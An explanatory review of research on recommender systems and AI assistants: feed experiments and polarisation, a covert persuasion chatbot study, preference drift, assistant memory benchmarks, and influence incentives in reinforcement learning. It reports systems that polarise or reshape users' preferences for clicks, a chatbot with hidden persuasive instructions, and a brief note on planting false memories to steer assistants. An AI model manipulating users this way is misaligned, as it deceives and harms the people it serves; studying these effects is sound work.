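The kind of content also seems to matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. This changed affective polarisation, which had not changed in the Meta experiments or in Gauthier's. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert warns against generalising from the size of the effect, which the researchers measured over a short period at the height of the 2024 US election, among users whose feeds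 were already full of politics.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

People who watch partisan videos may have already held partisan views, so a link between the two doesn't show that the videos changed anyone. Forcing people to watch a video avoids this problem but removes the choice that viewers normally have. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the recommendations but let viewers choose among them. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After an opening video, viewers picked the next one from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in all. Some viewers were shown two recommendations from each side. Others were shown three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that opposed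 it.

The researchers ran three studies of this kind and a fourth with a different design, and recruited 8,883 people in total. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The site recorded behaviour. In the first three studies, participants also completed attitude surveys about a week before the session and immediately after it.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. But random clicking would also have produced a shift of about 12 points, because the slanted lists contained more videos from one side. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence that people's tastes changed.

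Liu and colleagues scored policy attitudes from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations had almost no detectable effect on these scores. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage, where scores rose by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

The strength of the null results as evidence depends on how small an effect the studies could detect. The researchers calculated that each of the first three studies had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. An effect of 0.04 would mean, for example, that 16% of respondents moved up one step on every five-point question. The surveys did detect persuasion by the opening videos. Among moderates, some estimated effects of a conservative rather than a liberal opening video were two or three times the smallest effect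 of the recommendations that the studies could reliably detect.

The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole", a sequence of videos that grows steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Increasingly extreme sequences changed attitudes no more than sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout. Among moderates, only the side the videos took affected attitudes.

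Liu and colleagues accept that months of viewing could have effects that 23 minutes don't, that a small group of people may be unusually susceptible, and that YouTube's earlier algorithms may have done more harm. The video recommendations in their experiments also didn't use any of a viewer's history beyond the latest video, so the studies left out most of the feedback loop.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) included a feedback loop. In the experiment, 1,534 people picked one news article from a ranked list of ten on each of four topics, and each choice updated the ranking for later participants. In one version, everyone shared a ranking based on clicks alone. In the other, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings, and an article gained 101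 points instead of 1 if the reader said they would like or share it.

In the second version, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Readers with extreme views were the most willing to like and share, so their choices moved extreme articles up the list for more moderate readers on the same side. The study measured only behaviour. Because each person made only one choice per topic, the trend came from changes in the ranking and did not require anyone's preferences to change.

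### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial assistants and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. Everyone used an ordinary version for four weeks. The researchers then randomly split the participants into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

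Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes to basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app after five weeks to create more openings. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject. But the lack of openings explains only part of the gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received an argument, their estimate rose only to 0.068. They also used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each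 would offer. The third with the most predicted openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The arguments may have been too short. The covert chatbot devoted a median of 54 words per conversation to basic income, compared with 212 for the open one.

Timing probably contributed too. The survey came straight after the open conversation, whereas many of the covert remarks were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opportunity for such a remark in the last 24 hours, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.099, though this comparison isn't fully randomised because it depends on what people chose to talk about. In a separate test during the first four weeks, participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot, and for some of them the chatbot was instructed to favour it. Those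 participants' attitudes to social media became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later the difference had shrunk by two fifths, to 0.101.

Users were less inclined to keep using even the restrained covert version, which they rated as more biased than the ordinary chatbot. This version was also designed to contradict people, whereas an assistant that learns from engagement might agree with them. The experiment can't show what eight weeks of agreement would do.

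### Is induced change large or small?

Those who think systems change people substantially can point to X, where seven weeks of the ordinary algorithm changed the political attitudes of people who were already regular users. They can also cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 open conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Donating is a change in behaviour, and it cost people money. The Meta experiments may have found no effect because they came too late, after the algorithm had influenced whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues note that people became less polarised in a 2018 experiment when they left Facebook altogether, which also cut them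 off from the accounts they followed.

The argument that systems change users' preferences only slightly rests on the many interventions that left attitudes unchanged. Meta's researchers altered feeds for three months during a presidential election and detected no effect on polarisation. Partisanship didn't change on X either. Chatbots do change people's views when they openly try to persuade them, but people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot in ordinary use. If Netflix is typical, people watch what a recommender offers mostly because it has identified what they already like.

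The two sides are often talking about different outcomes. Behaviour responds within minutes, because people choose from what is in front of them. Opinions about current events sometimes respond within weeks, while party loyalties hardly respond at all. Even for a single feeling, the result depends on when researchers ask. Milli and colleagues questioned Twitter users after each tweet and found that engagement-ranked tweets left them with a worse view of their political opponents than chronological ones did. Guess and colleagues asked Facebook and Instagram users how they felt about opponents in general, weeks or months into the experiment, and found no difference. None of these field experiments measured whether users had come to enjoy different things, so none can test the models of exposure and satiation. Political attitudes are a poor substitute, since people may hold them more firmly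 than a taste for comedy clips.

If switching an algorithm on has effects that switching it off doesn't reverse, most existing experiments have run the less informative test, because they switched it off. Platforms usually make the algorithm the default, so it would make sense to study new users. An experiment could keep some of them on a chronological feed from their first day, before they had followed accounts the algorithm suggested.

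Length of exposure matters only if small effects accumulate. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on the safety of online platforms, illustrates this with Meta's data. Its *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of changing Facebook's ranking for a month and a half at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with nationwide growth in affective polarisation of 1.1. If an algorithm added 0.03 every month and a half and none of it faded, the total would reach 1.1 in under five years. Because an effect too small for the experiments to detect could account for the whole increase, the institute concludes that the experiments were too small to test the idea, though it sees other reasons for doubt. The chatbot study suggests that effects do fade. Its weekly surveys showed no build-up over the eight weeks, and the shift in attitudes to social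 media had shrunk within three weeks.

Detecting such small effects takes very large samples, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. By the standard formula, an experiment with two equal groups needs about 1,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.03, it needs about 17,400 in each. Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces these numbers, but people who drop out or ignore their assigned feed raise them.

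Even an experiment on millions of users would miss some effects. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm also influences what people post, because they learn what gets attention. Users in both groups of an experiment see those posts, so comparing the groups can't reveal their effect.

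## When the system's picture of the user goes out of date

A system can serve people worse each month even if it doesn't influence what they want. Suppose Ruth takes up running in April because a friend does, and by September she would rather watch training advice than recipes. If the recommender still relies on what she watched in spring, its user model is stale and it fills her homepage with recipes she no longer wants.

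A system can adjust to changing preferences by discarding old data, but a single click or rating is a poor guide to what someone wants. If the system discards data too quickly, it treats chance variation as a change of taste.

### How much history to use

Suppose Ruth rates every cooking video she watches, and the recommender estimates her current liking for them by averaging her last w ratings. If her liking falls by d stars from one rating to the next, the ratings in the average are about w/2 steps old, so the average is too high by about dw/2. Each rating also depends on the particular video and on Ruth's mood. If this noise has variance s² and is independent from one rating to the next, averaging w ratings reduces its variance to s²/w. The expected squared error is therefore about

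(dw/2)² + s²/w

A longer window makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3).

With s = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 17 ratings. The table compares this with shorter and longer windows. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Ratings averaged | Error from lag (stars) | Error from noise (stars) | Typical error (stars) |
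|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 17 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Averaging 100 ratings is as bad as using only the latest one. But in the recommender's own data, the long average looks better because it hardly changes from day to day.

The best window varies from viewer to viewer. For a viewer whose tastes never change, a window of 100 ratings gives a typical error of 0.05 stars, compared with 0.12 for a window of 17. Suppose another viewer's liking falls as fast as Ruth's, but she rates a tenth as many videos, so her liking changes by 0.1 stars between ratings. Her best window is about four ratings, which still gives a typical error of 0.32 stars, twice Ruth's. The system is therefore less accurate for occasional users, however well its designers tune it.

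Tastes can also change suddenly, as when someone becomes a vegetarian. An average of the last 17 ratings then takes 17 new ratings to clear out the old ones. At that point, an average of the last 100 is still 83% old ratings. Updating more often may not help if the system causes the change, as when customers learn from a seller's past prices.

### Regret when the best choice keeps changing

An inaccurate estimate does harm when it leads to worse choices. *Regret* measures that harm as the reward a system loses compared with a benchmark, usually the best single option in hindsight. Suppose Ruth prefers cooking videos for the first 50 of 100 recommendations and running videos for the rest, and opens 60% of videos of the kind she currently prefers and 20% of the other kind. A recommender that always shows cooking gets 40 clicks on average. Always showing running would also get 40, so the recommender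 has zero regret by the usual benchmark. A recommender that followed her tastes would get 60, so the regret is 20 clicks by that benchmark.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use the tougher benchmark, which picks the best option at every step. In their model, a system repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. The options' average rewards can change, but the total change over T steps can't exceed a budget V. (The total adds up, step by step, the largest change in any option's average reward.) They prove that no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than

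(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

A simple method comes close to this limit: run a standard learning algorithm for a fixed number of steps, discard everything it has learned, and start again. The best interval between restarts is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), so restarts should be more frequent when change is faster. The best averaging window scales the same way, as (1/d)^(2/3).

Dividing the limit by T gives the average loss per step, which is proportional to the cube root of V/T. If preferences change for a while and then settle, V stops growing and the average loss shrinks towards zero. If they keep changing at a steady rate, V grows along with T, and in the worst case the average loss never shrinks, however much data the system collects. Preferences would have to change eight times more slowly to halve it. The designers have to know V in advance to choose the interval between restarts, and in practice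 they would have to guess.

### Categories the system no longer shows

Suppose Ruth's recommender did detect that she had lost interest in cooking, and it stopped showing her recipes. If her interest returns the following spring, she has no recipes to click on, so the recommender can't detect the change. Averaging only her latest 17 ratings of cooking videos doesn't help either, because without new ratings, those 17 still date from when she was losing interest.

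To find out whether Ruth is interested in cooking again, the recommender has to keep showing her an occasional cooking video. Suppose it reserves one place in 50 for these videos, and Ruth would open 30% of them if her interest had returned and 2% if it hadn't. Once her interest returns, she first clicks on one after about 167 places on average, or 17 slates of ten. Before it returns, if she opens 30% of the videos that would otherwise fill the reserved places, the recommender loses about six clicks per 1,000 places, out of 300. Reserving one place in 500 loses a tenth as many clicks but takes ten times as long to detect the change.

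Restarting the algorithm has a similar effect, because it tries every option again once everything it learned has been erased. Ruth could also search for recipes, but she may not think to if she now sees the site as a place for videos about running.

### How fast do people's choices change?

Choosing a window requires estimating both noise and drift, which means asking the same people the same questions repeatedly. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

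On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. These figures include noise as well as drift, because someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may give different answers in the same session without having changed her mind.

Keswani and colleagues used a second measure that comes closer to drift. For each person and session, they fitted a simple model of how much weight the person gave each feature, then checked how often models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

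People varied widely around the average. The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, and 153 people fell into the group whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. For each person in this group, they trained a neural network on answers from one session and tested it on later answers. The error rate rose with the number of questions since training when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session. The trend for the second session fell just short of statistical significance. The rise was smaller in the other groups.

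When the networks were trained and tested on different parts of the same person's data, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict someone who gives different answers to the same question. Giving more weight to recent answers would help with people whose views are changing, but it would add noise for people who are merely inconsistent.

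Even a clear trend can be hard to interpret. The people whose answers were most consistent came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. A designer would want the system to ignore the effects of tiredness but adapt if people had worked out what mattered to them.

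The study shows that a model of someone's choices can become less accurate within two weeks, mainly for people who were hard to predict in the first place. It lasted days and was about hypothetical patients, so it doesn't measure how quickly musical taste or shopping preferences drift over a year.

### Assistants with memory

An AI assistant's memory usually consists of sentences, such as "Ruth is learning to make dumplings". New ratings gradually change an average, but a sentence stays the same until something edits or deletes it. Some assistants avoid choosing what to keep by reading the user's whole history before each answer, which takes a lot of computation. Others write a summary and revise it as they go. A third design, *retrieval*, stores many short records and looks up the ones most similar to the current request.

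*VitaBench 2.0* compares these designs on 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The assistant carries out a series of tasks for each user, such as ordering a delivery or booking a trip. The user's preferences change between some tasks, and the assistant has to infer these changes from conversations and browsing logs that also contain plenty of irrelevant material. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50% of tasks on average with the full history, 45% with a memory it managed itself and 43% with retrieval. Stronger models have come out since.

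Performance generally fell as a user's series of tasks went on. Stale memories or the growing length of the history could explain this, and the overall scores don't separate changed preferences from unchanged ones. But the Claude models averaged only 51% even when they were given each user's correct current preferences, so memory can't be the whole problem.

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests through more than a million real engagement events from 200 users of Meta's platforms over 30 days. Users kept returning to 77% of these interests, while 13% faded, 8% were newly emerging and 1% were short bursts. However, to protect privacy, each "user" combines the histories of about ten people with similar interests, so these shares may not match those of any individual.

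One of the benchmark's tests checks whether assistants stop relying on a user's expired interests. For example, a user might spend a week planning a cruise and later ask about something else. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% with a summary it had written itself, and relied on an outdated preference in 26% of its answers. It scored 73% with the full history. With Mem0, a commercial retrieval system, it scored 57% and relied on an outdated preference in 51% of answers. Coding agents that searched the user's files scored 65% to 66% and relied on outdated preferences in 37% to 40% of answers.

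In this test the summary beat the full history, the reverse of Claude's result on *VitaBench 2.0*. The likely reason is that dropping old information helps when it has expired but hurts when the task depends on an exact detail, such as a brand or an address. Retrieval does badly on expired interests because a note about a cruise still matches a question about holidays just as closely once the cruise is over.

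A bigger memory doesn't solve this. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.5's summary from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of facts that survived the repeated rewriting rose from 63% to 91%, but overall accuracy on the benchmark changed only modestly.

### Recording that a preference has changed

A summary that overwrites old entries loses information that may matter later. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who loves intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and then takes up gentle trail walks. An assistant that knows only about the walks can't tell that they are part of a recovery.

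EvoMem keeps a log of every revision to the memory, with the old entry, the new one, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. In a test of 505 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change over long conversations, the log raised accuracy from 47.3% to 49.0%, averaged over eight models, where guessing would give 25%. It helped most with questions about how a preference had developed over time, and slightly lowered accuracy on questions that required choosing between conflicting preferences.

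*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts this information in the memory itself. Each record gives a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded by a newer preference or retracted at the user's request. A small language model reads the history and the current request, then writes only the records relevant to that request. The assistant then reads about 500 tokens instead of 32,000.

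On 5,000 questions from an earlier version of PersonaMem, an assistant built on the model Qwen3.5 answered 53.7% correctly with this memory, compared with 48.9% with the best of the five other compact memories and 56.9% with the full history. On *VitaBench 2.0*, it completed 33% of tasks with this memory and 34% with the full history. An assistant built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 36% with this memory and 31% with the full history.

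Most of the improvement remains when preferences aren't labelled as current or outdated. When Lu and colleagues trained a version without the evidence, scope and status labels, the Qwen assistant's accuracy on the PersonaMem questions fell by only 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell to 40% when they hid the current request from the small model, so knowing what the user is asking about seems to matter more than knowing the history of each preference.

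The labels also work only if the assistant acts on them. In a small test on ten topics, both assistants answered nine of ten questions correctly when a newer preference had replaced an old one. When the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, the memory recorded the retraction every time, yet the Qwen assistant answered only one of ten questions correctly and the DeepSeek assistant two. Retractions may be harder to follow because the assistant learns only what to avoid, not what to do instead.

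A preference can also lose importance without becoming false. Ruth may always want meals that are cheap and quick, but care more about speed on weekdays. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Arithmetic*, estimate the current strength of each preference from the conversation. Their agent calculates the probability of each possible next word under each preference, then combines these probabilities, weighted by the preferences' strengths. The agent outperformed ReAct, a widely used agent framework, by more than 18.9% in conversational recommendation and 14.2% in personalised web tasks.

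### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Even an accurate and current memory can do harm if the assistant applies it to the wrong task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied assistants that operate software by filling in settings. In one scenario, the assistant's memory includes the fact that the user skims novels quickly. When asked to merge a large product catalogue, the assistant chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one. The "drift" in the title refers to these settings, and the user's preferences needn't have changed.

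The researchers wrote 105 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They compared an assistant with no memories of the user, one with neutral memories, and one with memories that showed a trait, such as impatience or thrift, in the user's private life. For each scenario, they measured the share of critical settings that changed for the worse compared with the assistant without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories of a trait.

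These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect also came from words shared by the memory and the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers used memories that described the same trait without sharing such words with the task, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

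Memory software can worsen the problem by dropping the context of a preference. It may shorten "skims novels" to "prefers speed", and the assistant can then no longer tell that the preference was about reading for pleasure. An attacker who can plant false memories could exploit the same weakness to change an assistant's actions without giving it any instructions.

To see whether real software is vulnerable, Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools for settings that match such traits, and flagged 10% of the tools. They then tried to produce the effect on copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. One of the vulnerable settings decides whether a new software project is private or public.

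Assistants also bring up memories when they shouldn't in tests that nobody tuned to cause this. *PersonaMem-v3* includes questions that an assistant should answer without mentioning what it knows about the user, such as a hotel request from someone who once looked into cosmetic surgery. Replacing the full history with a summary lowered GPT-5.5's score on these questions from 75% to 71% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57% to 70%. A memory design that makes one model less intrusive can therefore make another more so.

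Telling the assistant to ignore irrelevant memories helps only partly. With such an instruction, GPT-5.4's rate of worsened settings fell from 50% to 33%, still far above its 7% rate with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the 105 scenarios, where private life and work are unrelated. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61% of the relevant ones. One memory relevant to planning a meal was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which suggests that the user is a vegetarian.

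## Why an optimiser can gain by changing its users

A system usually scores worse when its user model is stale, but it can score better by changing its users. Suppose Ruth opens three of the ten cooking videos that her recommender offers each day. If she became a comedy fan, she would open six comedy clips out of ten. Converting her takes two weeks of comedy clips, during which she opens only one a day, so the recommender loses 28 clicks. After that it gains three clicks a day and makes up the loss in ten days. Counting from the first comedy clip, the recommender is 14 clicks behind after a week and 20 ahead after a month.

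A system has an *influence incentive* if it can score higher by changing its users than by leaving them as they are. Whether it acts on the incentive depends on how it learns and how much future reward it takes into account.

### Four premises

The general argument has four premises:

1. A system's reward depends on how users respond.
2. Users' responses depend on what they want.
3. The system's actions affect what users want.
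4. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so they bring in more reward.

If all four hold, an optimiser that counts future reward, and is strong enough to discover the connection, will tend to change its users.

Most recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are rewarded for engagement, according to *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025). A comedy fan will generally open more comedy than someone who dislikes it, and is easier to serve than someone whose interests are mild or changeable. Evidence that systems change what people want is more limited, since few experiments have measured lasting changes in taste.

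Some companies reward their systems for users' later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, values recommendations partly by what users do afterwards. The rewards reflect how deeply users engage with the rest of their session and whether they start using the site for things beyond their established interests. These rewards increased engagement and retention in online experiments, and several parts of the site now use them. Users may welcome a new interest, so an incentive to influence them isn't always a fault.

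A system can gain by changing its users without understanding or intending what it is doing. Training favours whatever behaviour earned more reward, and a click earns the same reward whether the system created the user's taste or the user already had it. The same applies to language models trained on user feedback, since their reward also comes from people's reactions.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

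Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Such shifts can also be desirable. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make drivers brake so that fewer of the crashes it predicts happen.

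They distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A recommender that learns only from its latest prediction may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, but the benefit comes later, so its training can keep the incentive hidden.

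Krueger and colleagues devised a prediction test to find out which training methods hide incentives. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so a bad prediction in one round makes the next one easier.

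Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds 0.25 to the loss on that number, but from the next round onwards it removes the loss of 1 on the other. The average loss falls to 1.25.

Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy. It adjusts the predictions after each round to reduce that round's error, and predicting 0.5 gives a larger error in that round than predicting zero. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The task and the loss stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often began to predict more than 0.5. A learner that does so by chance has an easier task later and a lower loss, so the procedure copies it.

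The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice. The table gives its reward.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the reward in the next round by 1. The agents had a discount factor of γ = 0, so they were supposed to ignore future rewards and defect. They did so without population-based training, but when it was used, many learned to cooperate. Cooperation was the unwanted result because it represents giving up reward now to create better conditions later, as a recommender would do by cultivating a profitable taste in its users.

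A learner can also fail this test without a population. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with γ = 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time. The agent usually repeats its last choice, so it mostly sees the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) and for defecting after defection (−0.5), which makes cooperation look better than it is. This happened only from a starting point the researchers had chosen, and otherwise the agent always learned to defect. Still, setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee a myopic system.

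The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raised her interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests earlier and more, and shifted the mix of users faster.

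The extra shift appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. This fits the premise that an optimiser must be strong enough to discover the connection. The pattern also depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests did, so it may not hold where users rarely leave but their interests change quickly.

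### Profile, polarise, profit

Reinforcement learning with a long horizon counts future reward by design, so it doesn't need a second layer of training to reveal delayed benefits. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines the consequences for a recommender of political articles.

They begin with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appeared in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A causal diagram of the system therefore needs a variable for the user's hidden interests. Recommendations can affect that variable, which creates a path:

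recommendation → later interests → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to raise its reward through the direct effect of recommendations on clicks. But they can't easily remove the indirect effect, where recommendations change users' interests and therefore what they click, because the system has to observe clicks to learn.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram to define two terms. *User tampering* is *learnable* if the system can affect a user's hidden interests and would raise its expected reward by doing so. The system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect interests. User tampering can therefore be learnable even if the system never learns to exploit it.

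The simulation tests whether a Q-learning recommender would change its users' preferences to get more clicks. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Users are strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right or strong right. A strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Showing her a right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, but it doesn't apply to centrists.

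With left-wing users, the trained recommender followed a consistent strategy:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses identified the user's leaning.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on but which polarised her.
- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which she was now much more likely to click on.

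Right-wing users got the reverse, and centrists mostly got centrist articles. The recommender also used this strategy on four types of user it had not been trained on, including one that started with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing articles.

An optimiser can get more clicks overall by first showing a user articles she is less likely to click on. Suppose the polarising factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles produces 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing articles first produces only 0.7 clicks, but it raises her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the 75% ceiling. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing articles, then produce about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

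Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever had got the most clicks per article. It earned similar rewards, so they conclude that the trained recommender settled on tampering even though a safer policy would have done about as well. But about a third of the random articles came from the side the user opposed, so the cruder recommender polarised users too, and some of its reward may have come from that. We therefore can't tell from its results how much a recommender would earn without polarising anyone.

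The researchers used ordinary Q-learning because, unlike the deep-learning versions common in industry, it provably converges on the best policy. Their result is therefore good evidence that tampering is the best policy in this simulated world, but weaker evidence that an industrial system would find such a policy among millions of items.

### When the person giving the reward changes

The simulations leave open how generally influence pays. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the question with an extension of the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. The standard model consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, lets the reward function change with the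 person. It has five parts, (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it is broader than "preference" as used above.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
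- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The same step can get different rewards from different versions of the same person, so a designer has to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, but a recommender trained on clicks in effect uses *real-time reward*, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Over a horizon of H steps, it maximises the expected value of

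R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H)

where θ₀ is the user's cognitive state at the first step, θ₁ her state at the second, and so on.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy *influences* a user if her cognitive states evolve differently under it than they would if the system did nothing. An influence incentive exists if every optimal policy influences her. This definition includes accidental side effects as well as changes that increase the system's reward. It also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is awkward to define for a recommender because it has to show something. In one example, they treat ordinary news as the default, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

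### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob gives a reward of −100 for being shown one. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 for each one after that. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

| Step | Bob when the system acts | Reward for showing a conspiracy theory | Running total |
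|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Conspiracy theorist | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | Conspiracy theorist | +100 | +100 |

If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, a system with a horizon of one step leaves him alone, and a system with a horizon of two steps earns zero whether or not it influences him. With three or more steps, the optimal policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, because his objection counts as −100 only once, while his later approval counts as 100 at each step after that. If the system instead discounts future reward by a factor γ and has no final step, influencing him is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5. Kasirzadeh and Evans used γ = 0.999.

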